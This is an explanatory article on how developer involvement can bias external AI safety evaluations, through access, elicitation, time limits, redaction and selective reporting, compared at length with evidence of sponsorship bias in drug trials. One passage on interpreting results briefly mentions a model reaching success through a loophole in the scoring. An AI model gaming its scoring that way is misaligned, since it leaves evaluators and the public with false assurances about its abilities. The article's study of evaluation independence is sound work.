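# Does developer involvement bias external AI safety evaluations, and which safeguards work?

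## How outside evaluators depend on developers, and where bias can enter

An external AI safety evaluation is a test or review of an AI model, or of the safety practices of the company that builds it (the developer), by people the developer does not employ. Many of these evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a person break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Others test whether the model's protections against misuse hold up under attack. Outsiders can do some of this work with the public product, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model. Outside evaluators therefore usually depend on the developer for access, tools, information, staff time and sometimes money. The question is whether that dependence biases their findings.

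Developers also test their own models, which they know better than anyone else. The US government report *Independent Evaluations* (NTIA, 2024) says self-assessments benefit from developers' access to relevant material, but warns that a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, wrote that outside evaluators may help to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement a company's expertise.

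People in the field distinguish first-party evaluation (the developer tests its own model), second-party evaluation (a contractor tests it for the developer) and third-party evaluation (someone independent tests it), but they disagree about where a paid outsider belongs. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, reserve "third party" for people without commercial or contractual ties to developers. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, treats the same three categories as points on a spectrum of independence. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an auditing convention in which a third party is any ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. Under that convention, a consultant the company hires for a month can count as a third party, though they note that others would not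 call this external oversight because the company is paying.

The distinction matters because a typical pre-release evaluator is close to the boundary between a second and a third party. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it offers all of them compensation, which some decline. OpenAI calls them third parties, but they look more like second parties under the California definitions.

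Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) offer a better test of independence than the label in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. They ask whether evaluators can choose their methods, interpret their results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They also separate authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it needs, such as computing power, funding and the model itself, since an evaluator may have the first without the second. Developers currently hold most of both kinds of authority. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it.

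### What sponsorship bias is

A sponsor pays for a study or supplies something needed to carry it out, and has an interest in the result. A developer that provides its model to evaluators is therefore a sponsor, even if it pays them nothing. Sponsorship bias is a systematic shift in results or conclusions towards what the sponsor would prefer, whether intended or not. Medical researchers mostly tie the term to money. For example, *Industry Sponsorship bias*, an entry in the Catalog of Bias, defines it as a tendency for a study's methods and results to support the funder's interests.

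Bias differs from random error. If an evaluator runs the same test on the same model ten times, some scores will be too high and some too low, and more runs will bring the average closer to the truth. More runs do not reduce bias. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) describes bias as a distortion that produces an error in the estimated size of an effect, and it can enter at any stage from the conception of a study to the discussion of its results. For example, if an evaluator only ever sees a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions, a thousand extra runs will give her a very precise but wrong estimate of what the model can do.

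Sponsorship bias does not require fraud either, since every number in a biased study can be correct. One mechanism listed in the Catalog of Bias is a research question whose answer is "true but misleading".

Honest differences in method can be hard to tell apart from bias. Suppose one evaluator gives ten models the same plain prompt to compare them on equal terms, while another spends two weeks trying to get the best possible performance from a single model. They will get different scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, allows outside evaluators to use either design, depending on what they want to learn. Such choices amount to bias when they favor the sponsor across many studies, for instance if weak prompts appear mainly where a low score suits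 the developer. A reader can therefore rarely diagnose sponsorship bias from one report.

The result a developer would prefer depends on the test. In a test for danger, it usually gains from a low score, since a high one may delay the release or force the company to add protections. In a coding or mathematics benchmark, it gains from a high score, which attracts customers. Some skills, such as finding flaws in software, are both selling points and hazards. Developers also have an interest in accurate results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that passing rigorous audits gives developers a competitive advantage, but also that audits can catch problems before they turn into costly incidents. Anyone looking for sponsorship bias should therefore write down the expected direction before seeing the results, because otherwise either a surprisingly low or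 a surprisingly high score will look like proof of bias.

### One evaluation from start to finish

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies research integrity, described four points where bias can enter health research: the question, the method, the conduct of the study and the publication of its results. Bias can enter an AI evaluation at the same four points. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer before they start, because they need its permission and its model.

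Suppose a company is about to release a model and wants outsiders to test how much the model could help someone attack a computer network. The company's choice of evaluator is already a channel of bias, meaning a step at which a sponsor's involvement can change the result. It could pick a group known for finding problems, pick one whose methods rarely find many, or invite nobody. Brundage and colleagues write that developers typically grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

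A group invited to evaluate one model would probably like to be invited back for the next. Adan and colleagues, drawing on work by Meredith Whittaker, describe an implicit pressure on people who depend on industry infrastructure to avoid findings that might lose them their access, even if nobody censors anything. This pressure must vary with how much a group has to lose. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote on the forum LessWrong that losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome for Redwood but far from fatal.

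Next, the developer and the evaluator agree on which question to test. "Can the model exploit a known flaw in a small program?" and "Can it take over a defended company network by itself in three days?" are both about cyberattacks, but a reassuring answer to the first is little evidence about the second. OpenAI describes its independent lab evaluations as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. In other cases it has asked outsiders to review its internal methods and results because, it says, few organisations have the resources to repeat the experiments. Buck thinks people too often lump these two jobs together, since producing new facts takes different skills from analysing evidence the company already has. The two jobs are also open to different kinds of bias. A reviewer of the company's evidence depends on what the company chose to collect and show.

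The question also needs a comparator, a baseline for measuring the model's danger. An evaluator might compare people using the new model with people who have only internet search, or compare the new model with last year's. If last year's model was already good at helping hackers, comparing the new one with it can make the new one look harmless ("no meaningful increase in risk"), while the comparison with internet search makes it look alarming. Giving the rival medicine at a poor dose can skew a drug trial in a similar way.

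Then the company hands over a model, and here the channel is access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

- With black-box access the evaluator can put questions to the model and read its answers.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and may let the evaluator train the model further on her own data.
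- White-box access opens up the internal states in full.

Which version of a model evaluators receive matters as much as how deeply they can access it. A model with its protections switched on may refuse a task it could easily do, so an evaluator measuring its ability needs a version without them. OpenAI reports that it gave groups testing for cyber and biological risks early versions both with and without such protections. Evaluators also have a better idea of where to look if they know what went into the training data or what the company's own tests found.

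Even with the right version, someone has to get the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training, which evaluators call elicitation. Much depends on the "harness", the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed steps, yet never finish it in a simpler one. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. It sends evaluators guidance on elicitation for its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent.

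When a developer advises an outside evaluator on how to test its model, the result is plausibly more accurate, because nobody knows the model better. But the evaluator's estimate of the most the model can do then depends partly on advice from a company with a stake in that estimate. Excluding the developer would remove this conflict of interest but would plausibly make the estimate less accurate.

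The time a developer allows for testing can also bias the results. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days, with some arrangements allowing less than a week. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build custom tools or repeat failed tests, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. The likely error is a missed danger, although a rushed team can also raise a false alarm that a second run would have corrected. The company may have ordinary reasons for a short deadline, but the effect on what evaluators catch is the same. Staff have to supervise the testing, the release date is approaching, and a model that keeps changing may no longer match the tested version by the end of a long evaluation.

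After testing, someone has to analyze and interpret the results. They must decide whether a refusal counts as a failure, how to score a success the model reached through a loophole in the scoring, and whether a 12% success rate at breaking into a network is low or alarming, given that an attacker can try again. The evaluator may make these choices one way in its report and the developer another way in its own summary, and readers often cannot check either. Buck describes reports whose conclusions rest on undisclosed facts, so readers learn only that someone has seen the private evidence and thinks things look fine.

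The last step is publication. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Some review is justified because a careless report could reveal trade secrets or instructions for an attack. But a company that can remove passages for good reasons may also be able to remove embarrassing ones. The risks are redaction, in which the developer has information removed before publication, and selective reporting, in which some results are omitted or changed because of what they show.

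A developer can also disclose nothing, which leaves outside raters with two flawed options, according to Buck. If they score the company on their best guess, any company whose true results are worse than that guess benefits from staying silent. If they mark the company down for its silence, it can tell its staff that the raters have no idea what is going on. Buck reports that something like this happened when the project AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor initial score on security for disclosing little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

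### When sponsored results look better

All of these could shift a result. The obvious first step in finding out whether they do is to collect many AI evaluations, say two hundred, and count whether those with heavy developer involvement report low danger more often than the rest. Researchers have made similar counts for drug trials and found that manufacturers' trials report more favourable results.

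The count alone would not prove influence. A drug company may spend its trial budget on the products it already has reason to believe in, and those products would do better whoever ran the trials. Likewise, developers that have worked hard on safety may be the most willing to let outside evaluators in. Evaluators with deep access might also be right to clear a model that outsiders had misjudged from the public version. Selection could also hide a real bias towards reassurance, if companies seek outside help mainly with the models that worry them.

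Bero told the National Academies workshop that studies comparing sponsored with unsponsored research can establish that a difference exists but do not explain how it came about. To investigate that, researchers have compared study plans with the published articles, read internal company documents released through legal settlements, and interviewed the scientists involved. An experiment would provide stronger evidence by giving two equally skilled teams the same model, one on the developer's usual terms and the other with full access and freedom to publish, and comparing their conclusions. Such direct measurements are scarce in AI safety.

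*The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* argues on philosophical grounds that "industry bias" is an unhelpful concept, because commercial money damages research only through mechanisms that can affect any study, whoever funds it. This seems right about the mechanisms. A badly chosen comparator, for example, misleads no matter who paid for the study, and any remedy has to change the comparator. But a reader who knows the sponsor still knows which mechanisms to check first and in which direction to expect the error.

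### What a clean report is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the terms of access can matter even when the evaluator is completely honest. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Now suppose that restricted access cuts the catch rate to 45% and changes nothing else. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe, which gives the following:

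| | Full access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models the test catches | 180 | 90 |
| Dangerous models with a clean report | 20 | 110 |
| Safe models with a clean report | 720 | 720 |
| Chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous | 20 / 740, about 3% | 110 / 830, about 13% |

If *p* is the prior chance of danger, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a model is dangerous despite a clean report is *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]. A clean report divides the odds of danger by nine with full access but by only about 1.6 with restricted access, so the reader learns rather little in that case.

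Selective reporting can make a clean report weaker evidence of safety even when evaluators have full access. If a developer hires two teams with full access that make mistakes independently, and publishes one clean report if either team produces one, the chance that a dangerous model gets a clean report rises from 10% to 19%. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous rises from about 3% to nearly 5%. In this example, losing access does more harm than hiding the second report, though other numbers could reverse that.

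Readers who know that access was restricted can correct the estimate to 13%, but those who assume full access will believe 3% and underestimate the danger, even though no one has lied. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how much time and what depth of access an outside evaluator had, whether the developer paid, and whether the evaluator was free to disclose its findings.

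## Drug trials: what changes when the manufacturer is the sponsor

Medicine has the best measurements of sponsorship bias, because companies and independent researchers often test the same kinds of product, and authors usually disclose who paid. In 2017 Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and three colleagues pooled many of these measurements in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They found 75 papers that had each sorted a set of drug or device studies by sponsor and compared the groups' results. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, and researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s.

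The review reports its findings as risk ratios, each of which is the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of independent studies with that feature. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable results, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The confidence interval gives the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

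| Feature of the study | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Adequate blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

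These ratios are based on counts of verdicts, so they don't measure how much better the sponsored drugs looked. Nineteen papers reported on the size of the effect, but their measures differed too much for Lundh's team to combine. The figure for harms is too uncertain to use because its interval runs from well below 1 to nearly 3. Sponsored studies might report harms much more favourably than other studies, or somewhat less favourably.

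Sponsored studies were also less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their results. The ratio was 0.83, so if results and conclusions agreed in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. Reading only the conclusions is therefore riskier with a sponsored study, though only six papers measured this agreement.

The Cochrane team compared sponsored studies with the others on the standard checks for risk of bias. It found no difference in whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether recruiters could foresee the next assignment, whether researchers lost track of too many patients, or whether authors left out outcomes they had measured. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment. The team concluded that there is an industry bias which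 standard assessments cannot explain.

This can happen because the checks mostly assess how well a team carried out the trial it chose to run. A company can randomise perfectly, blind everybody, lose no patients to follow-up and still compare its drug with a rival drug given at an ineffective dose. Reviewers also can't assess unpublished trials.

### The same two drugs under different sponsors

The Cochrane figures could arise without bias if companies pay for trials of their better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) removes that explanation by comparing trials in which parties with different financial interests tested the same pair of drugs. Such trials are common, and the quality of both drugs is the same in each.

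Oostrom illustrates the argument with seventeen randomised, double-blind trials comparing two antidepressants, Effexor, which Wyeth introduced in 1993, and Eli Lilly's bestseller Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in twelve of the fourteen trials funded by Wyeth alone, but in only one of the three with other funding. The contrast is striking, but the numbers are small. If the thirteen wins had fallen at random among the seventeen trials, there would be about a 12% chance that the three with other funding contained at most one of them. The argument itself rests on a much larger collection of trials.

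That collection comes from two existing reviews that were meant to cover every double-blind trial of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. The main analysis uses 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who get the same treatment). Oostrom counts an arm as sponsored if the drug's manufacturer or marketer funded the trial, employed an author, supplied the data through its website, or was listed among the authors' conflicts of interest. Just under half of the arms qualify.

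In trials where paroxetine's maker was involved, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials where its maker was not involved, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine versus placebo is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points. Subtracting the placebo group's response rate removes anything that raised response rates equally in both groups, such as a set of patients who were likely to recover anyway. Oostrom repeated this calculation for 42 combinations of treatments, some with very few trials, and the effect was positive in 31.

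To combine everything, Oostrom estimates a regression:

*y* = α + β × *Sponsor* + γ*X* + *G* + ε

Here *y* is how far an arm beat the placebo, or the weakest arm if the pair had no placebo. *Sponsor* is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not. *X* is the rating scale and the publication period, and ε is everything left over. The important term is *G*, a separate baseline for each drug in each pair. With it, Effexor's results against Prozac are compared only with its results in other trials against Prozac, and pairs whose sponsorship never varied contribute nothing to β, the sponsorship effect.

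Psychiatrists score depression and schizophrenia on different scales, so Oostrom expresses all results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results spread. The estimated effect of sponsorship, β, is 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.27. This is about half the average arm's advantage over the placebo or least effective arm in its trial, which was 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, against an average of 39%, and 10 points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, against an average of 24%.

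An "unsponsored" trial here is one that the drug's own maker did not fund. The maker of the other drug funded many of these trials, and only 54 of the published trials had no company with a stake in any arm. The effect was 0.25 among pairs that only companies had tested, because those comparisons set trials funded by a firm that wanted the drug to win against trials funded by a firm that wanted it to lose. It was 0.16 among pairs with at least one trial free of company interests. The smaller number is the better estimate of how far a sponsored result lies from a disinterested one.

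Timing also complicates the comparison, because within a pair, sponsored trials appeared about four years earlier than the others. A drug whose first trials overstate its benefit by chance is more likely to win approval, and its later results will then tend to be closer to its true effect, whoever pays for the trials. When Oostrom adjusts for the time since approval, the effect drops from 0.17 to about 0.14, so chance can explain some of it but probably not most. The effect falls further, to 0.10, if large trials are given more weight than small ones. For antipsychotics alone, it is 0.09 and could be zero.

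### Whether sponsors run trials differently or publish them differently

Oostrom then asks how the effect arises. A company could design a trial that favors its drug, or it could run an ordinary trial and publish the results only if they are favorable.

To test whether companies designed trials to favour their own drugs, Oostrom predicted how well each drug should have done from the dose, the trial's length and size, the patients' age, sex and severity of illness, and how many dropped out. If companies were picking favourable conditions, their drugs should have had better predicted results, but predicted results accounted for only 0.006 of the 0.17, or about 4%. The interval around that figure runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still explain a good deal. The data also lack features that might matter, such as how closely staff monitored the patients and the patients' other illnesses.

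The evidence on publication is stronger. The collection includes 77 trials that were never published in a journal but whose results the reviewers obtained. Among sponsored arms, a result one standard deviation better was associated with a 15-point higher chance of publication. Among unsponsored arms, the difference was 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The share of the sponsorship effect that unpublished trials explain depends on how many are still hidden. Adding the known unpublished trials to the analysis cuts the effect by 20%, but most unpublished trials never become known. Oostrom checked 163 antidepressant trials that companies and researchers had publicly registered between 2006 and 2010, and found results in the collection for only 23% of them, which suggests that about four trials were run for every visible one. If each known unpublished trial represents four like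 it, the effect falls by about half. If the whole collection contains only a quarter of the trials that were run, and the missing trials resemble the known unpublished ones, the effect falls by about 90%.

The claim that publication explains most of the effect therefore depends on the last of these scenarios. Oostrom calls the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and the standard errors are large. Other evidence in the data gives the claim some support, since the effect shrank after journals began to require preregistration in 2005. A reader might reasonably put more weight on the direction than on the 90% figure, and consider a range from half to nine tenths a fairer summary.

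This is compatible with Cochrane's finding that sponsored and independent studies did not differ in selective outcome reporting. Cochrane checked for outcomes missing from published papers, while Oostrom counts whole trials that went unpublished.

### How the comparator can decide the winner

Oostrom's main estimate holds the comparison drug fixed, so it leaves out whatever a company gains by choosing that drug. To address this, for each drug, Oostrom separately looked at how well the comparison drugs had performed in their other trials. They were 0.13 standard deviations weaker when the drug's maker sponsored the trial. Companies do test better drugs than academics and governments do, consistent with the innocent explanation, but they also compare them with weaker drugs.

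Even a strong rival drug can lose if the trial puts it at a disadvantage. Heres, Davis and colleagues, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), studied trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. They took 30 abstracts of company-funded trials, replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", hid the doses and asked two doctors, who did not know who had paid for the trials, which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors agreed on every abstract, and judged that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies sponsored them.

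The doctors' six-point scale had no option for a tie, so they had to favor one drug even when an abstract described the drugs as about equal. Some of the 27 wins may therefore reflect only the tone of the abstract. That would still be a bias, since busy doctors often read only the abstract, but a smaller one than 27 clear wins would suggest.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for possible sources of bias, and dosing was an obvious one. Studies from the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Some later trials still allowed up to 12 mg. Risperidone's own maker used 2 to 6 mg in its trials, while its competitors consistently used higher doses, which makes a drug look harder to tolerate. Olanzapine was often underdosed instead. Several trials capped it at 15 mg a day, which excluded the most effective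 dose of 20 mg and so made the drug look less effective.

The speed of dosing can also matter. Doctors can start some of these drugs at full strength but have to raise the dose of others in steps, and a drug that needs two weeks to reach its proper dose has less time to work in a short trial. Patients' histories can matter too. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of the newer drugs arrived, so a trial could easily recruit people whom risperidone had already failed to help, and researchers rarely reported whether they had excluded such patients.

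Oostrom recounts a dispute over two findings that could both be true, because they concerned different patients. A review without company funding had found that the herb St John's wort helped with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial and reported that the herb did not work for major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters did not recommend it for them.

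Many trials set out to show that a new drug is "non-inferior", meaning not worse than the existing one by more than an agreed margin. This is often a sensible goal, for instance when the new drug is safer or cheaper. But someone has to choose the margin, and a generous one gives the new drug a less visible advantage. Heres and colleagues found trials in which a drug with just over 60% of its rival's effect would have counted as non-inferior.

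Suppose the rival improves patients' scores by 20 points and the margin is set at 60% of that, or 12 points. The new drug improves them by 16, and the trial is large enough to put its true effect between 13 and 19. The whole range is above 12 but below 20, so the company can announce that its drug is non-inferior even though the trial has shown that it is worse than the rival.

Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, measured how often head-to-head trials had favourable results. They drew a random half of the trials published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared active treatments directly and had at least 100 participants. Companies funded 182 of these, which included 82% of all participants. They counted a trial as favourable if, on at least one main outcome, the new treatment did better than the old one or stayed within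 the non-inferiority or equivalence margin. Of the 57 company-funded trials designed to show non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 were favourable.

The design alone does not seem to guarantee that. Subtracting the company-funded trials from the totals leaves 28 others with the same kind of design, and 20 of them (71%) were favourable, compared with 96% of the company-funded ones. Across all designs, Flacco and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.8 for industry funding (interval 1.6 to 4.7). Odds are successes divided by failures, so if half of the other trials were favourable, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that 74% of the industry-funded ones were. These figures have the same weakness as the Cochrane review, because the companies may have been testing better drugs. A firm may also wait to fund a large non-inferiority trial until it is nearly sure the drug will pass.

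One remedy would be for rivals to run trials together, since each would object to a poor dose of its own drug, but they almost never do. Of the 182 company-funded trials, Flacco and colleagues found three in which two companies jointly paid to compare one's product with the other's. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* reports a similar pattern among the 15 companies with the most registered trials. A single company sponsored 82% of their 577 trials, and in 67% every product compared belonged to one company. Heres and colleagues suggest the smaller step of asking the competitor what dose of its drug to use.

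These suspicions about dosing are hard to reconcile with Oostrom's finding that design explains about 4% of the sponsorship effect. Part of the explanation is that Heres and colleagues never showed that the doses changed any result. They acknowledge this, and add that only repeating the trial without the flaw could settle the question. Oostrom's data are also mostly about antidepressants, and include the starting dose but not the schedule for raising it or the patients' past treatment. Hidden trials are probably the larger problem for antidepressants. In head-to-head trials of antipsychotics, design remains a serious possible cause of the sponsorship effect, though nobody has proved it.

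A biased trial can still favour the better drug. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine worked better than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone better than quetiapine. Pooling trials by competing companies may cancel some of their biases, but it cannot remove a bias they share.

### Company staff and investigators with financial ties

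Companies have the opportunity to influence a trial at every stage, even when a university professor's name comes first on the paper. Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018), in *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, examined 200 recent trials from leading medical journals. Companies had paid for all of them in full, and each had at least one academic author. The papers themselves describe the division of labour as follows:

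| Stage | Trials in which the funder took part | Trials in which academic authors took part |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 92% | 84% |
| Data analysis | 73% | 40% |
| Writing | 87% | 99% |

The corresponding author, who answers for the paper, was an academic in 96% of the trials, but academics took part in the analysis in only 40%. Academics did everything without the funder or a contract research organisation, a firm that companies hire to run trials, in just eight of the 200 trials.

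Rasmussen and colleagues also wrote to the lead academic author of each trial, and 80 answered their questions. Only 29 said that academics had the final say on the design. Seventeen described work by company or contractor staff that the published paper had left out or had not credited to anyone by name. In three trials whose authors "vouch for the data", the lead academic said they had not had access to all of it.

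Most respondents were still content with the arrangement. Sixty-seven were still working with the funder or would do so again, nine reported disagreements, and three said the company had delayed publication. One said they had insisted on a placebo group for safety reasons, against the sponsor's wishes, and the trial included one. Another wrote, "ultimately, despite our input, these are studies done by the company". The 40% who replied may not be typical, and people who depend on a company for their next trial have a reason not to criticize it.

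None of this measures bias. Company statisticians may be excellent, and Heres and colleagues credit industry trials with better data management and detailed knowledge of the drug. The independent antipsychotic trials in their sample were often very small, with as few as nine patients in a group. Rasmussen and colleagues do show that an academic name on a paper is poor evidence that an academic controlled the work.

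More recent trials look much the same. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, studied the 600 most-cited trials of those years. Companies helped fund 409 of them, and company analysts worked on 280. Of the 409, 89% reached conclusions favouring the sponsor's product (92% when companies were the only funders and 80% when they shared the cost). These percentages probably overstate the usual success rate, since doctors are more likely to cite trials of treatments that work. The 303 trials funded only by companies were more likely than the rest to make their full protocol available (92% against 72%), but only one of them had made its data available to outsiders.

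Investigators can also have personal financial ties to a drug's maker, such as consulting fees, travel or shares. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, examined whether the lead investigators in a random sample of 195 drug trials from 2013 had such ties. Investigators with ties tend to run company-funded trials, so the effect of the ties is hard to separate from the effect of the funding. Lundh and Bero (2017), in *The ties that bind*, give this overlap as one reason earlier studies had disagreed.

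Ahn and colleagues therefore adjusted for the source of funding. The odds of a positive result were still 3.57 times as high when the investigator had a financial tie (confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7). If half of the trials without ties were positive, 78% of those with ties would be. Adjusting further for trial size, phase, comparator and other features barely changed the estimate.

The financial tie may not have caused the result. A company could seek out the specialists who work on its most promising drugs, or start inviting an investigator to give paid talks after a trial goes well. Salomeh Keyhani, who co-wrote the study, told Wood in *Conflicting Results* that a study of this kind can only show an association. She added that it would be naive to think financial ties have no effect on an investigator. The finding is a reason to ask outside AI evaluators about their consulting work and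 shares, as well as who paid for the test.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Evidence for a sponsorship effect in surgery is about evenly split. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a new review, lists 11 earlier studies from various surgical fields. Five found that industry-funded trials had more positive outcomes, and six did not. The only two that searched for trials systematically, one in orthopaedics and one in ear, nose and throat surgery, were among the six. Small studies can easily miss a real effect, so these results don't rule one out in surgery, but the effect found in drug trials may not be the same size in other fields.

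In animal research, industry sponsorship can even have the opposite effect on results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of whether statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, protect against the narrowing of arteries, and found larger effects in the studies without industry money. But the conclusions favoured the drug more often in industry-sponsored studies (18 of 19) than in the others (21 of 28), although a gap of that size could still be chance.

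A plausible reason for the smaller effects is that a company at this stage is deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials, and misleadingly good animal data would cost it money. An academic laboratory doesn't pay for those trials, and a striking result helps it publish. The company's interests would be different a few years later, when it had a finished drug to sell.

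## Antidepressant trials: unpublished results and what registration changed

Oostrom could only estimate how many antidepressant trials never appeared in a journal. Researchers can count the unpublished trials that companies ran to win US approval, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, receives the results even if they are never published. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application. The trial's protocol must state in advance which outcome will decide the result and how the company will analyse it. After the trial, the company reports the result using that method and gives the raw data to the FDA, whose statisticians run their own analyses.

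Erick Turner reviewed drug studies at the FDA from 1998 to 2001, according to CBS News. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) later compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on the same trials. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. Some reviews were on the agency's website, and colleagues had obtained the older ones through freedom-of-information requests. The team looked for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the company, if necessary by certified letter with a deadline.

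| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | No publication found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

"Questionable" mostly means that the drug missed its main outcome but did well on several secondary ones. Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published as successes and 3 were published as not positive. In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared successful, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, successful.

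In all 11 recast trials, the drug had not significantly outperformed placebo on the outcome chosen in advance, and the article highlighted a different, favourable result. Nine articles omitted the planned outcome, and two made it less prominent. This practice, called outcome switching, is hard to detect from the article alone because few of the articles said which outcome was the main one. Turner and colleagues had to treat the first reported comparison with placebo as the main result.

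The average benefit over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so the published effect was about a third too large. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The published trials alone average 0.37 by the FDA's figures, so missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the gap, and the way the articles reported their results accounts for the other 0.04. The benefit was still real, since each of the 12 drugs beat placebo in the pooled data from all of that drug's trials.

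Companies sponsored all 74 trials, so the study cannot show whether independent researchers would have done better. It also cannot show whether companies never submitted the failed trials or journal editors rejected them. Oostrom found that good results increased the chance of publication mainly for sponsored drugs. This suggests that the companies were responsible, since editors who preferred good results would presumably have done so for every drug. Editors are also unlikely to have switched the outcomes in the 11 recast trials, though authors may have done so to please them. The count of 22 unpublished failures is probably a little high, because the team ignored articles that combined several trials.

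### The newer antidepressants

Fourteen years later, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four drugs that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. The companies had run 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and half of the trials succeeded, about the same share as for the older drugs. All 15 successes were published accurately in journals. Of the 15 failures, 7 (47%) were published as failures, compared with 11% for the older drugs (4 of 37 failed trials in the follow-up's count, 3 of 36 in the original's).

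Six of the other eight failed trials were never published. The remaining two were published in a single paper, which pooled their results and reported a significant benefit. That paper didn't use the planned method of handling patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned method, the benefit was no longer significant.

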